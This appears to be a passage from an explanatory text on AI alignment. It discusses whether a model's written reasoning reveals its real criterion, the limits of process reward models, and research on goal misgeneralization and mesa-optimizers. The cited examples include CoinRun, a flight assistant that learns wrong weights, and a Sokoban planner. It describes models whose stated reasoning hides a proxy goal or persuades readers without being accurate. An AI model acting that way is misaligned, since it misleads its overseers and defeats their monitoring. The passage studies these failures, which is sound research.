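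Suppose a language model controls the warehouse robot and writes, "Route A gets to the bay sooner, so take route A." A model that ranks routes by whether they end on green floor could write the same sentence in every training warehouse. It would use "bay" for whatever place it ranks highest, and training would not change that usage. The text therefore shows which route the model ranked highest, but not necessarily the criterion it used.

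The model may also make some of the choice before it writes anything. Claude 3.5 Haiku had chosen "rabbit" as its rhyme before it began the line, and the text showed no trace of this. Training a model on how good its reasoning looks may also make the reasoning more convincing to readers without making it more accurate, as happened with the answers in the experiment on human evaluators.

Developers can train a separate model, called a process reward model, to score each step of the reasoning. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* notes that the evidence for this comes mainly from mathematics. That evidence supports checking individual steps, but it doesn't show that a process reward model would detect an agent pursuing the wrong objective over a long task. Each step toward the wrong objective could be correct, as on the route to the canteen mat.

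### A planner and its criterion in one system

The full argument predicts a network that contains a learned planner and ranks its plans by a criterion that differs from the base objective. None of these experiments demonstrates both in the same network. Langosco and colleagues state that their work doesn't demonstrate a mesa-optimizer, and that goal misgeneralization can occur without one. Shah and colleagues define the failure so that it requires neither search nor an internal representation of a goal. The rule "keep moving right" would explain most of the CoinRun agent's behaviour, and the rule "follow your partner" would explain the sphere-visiting agent's.

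People can easily build a system with both parts. Shah and colleagues describe a simple assistant that ranks flights by a weighted sum of their price, their number of stops and whether they leave at night. The user, Alice, dislikes all three, and her true weights are −1, −5 and −3. In two past choices, she took a non-stop night flight because the alternatives had stops. Weights of 1, −5 and 2 explain both choices equally well. If the assistant learns those weights, it will compare flights accurately by them and book her an expensive night flight. But its designers wrote the comparison and the form of the criterion, so training only had to supply the three weights.

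Among networks that nobody designed to search, the Sokoban player that Taufeeque and colleagues analysed comes closest to an internal planner with a proxy criterion. It plans, but the researchers did not locate a separate criterion in it, and its choices conflicted with the reward only after they altered its plans. The maze network's target is partly separable and sometimes wrong in ordinary use, but nobody has shown that the network plans.
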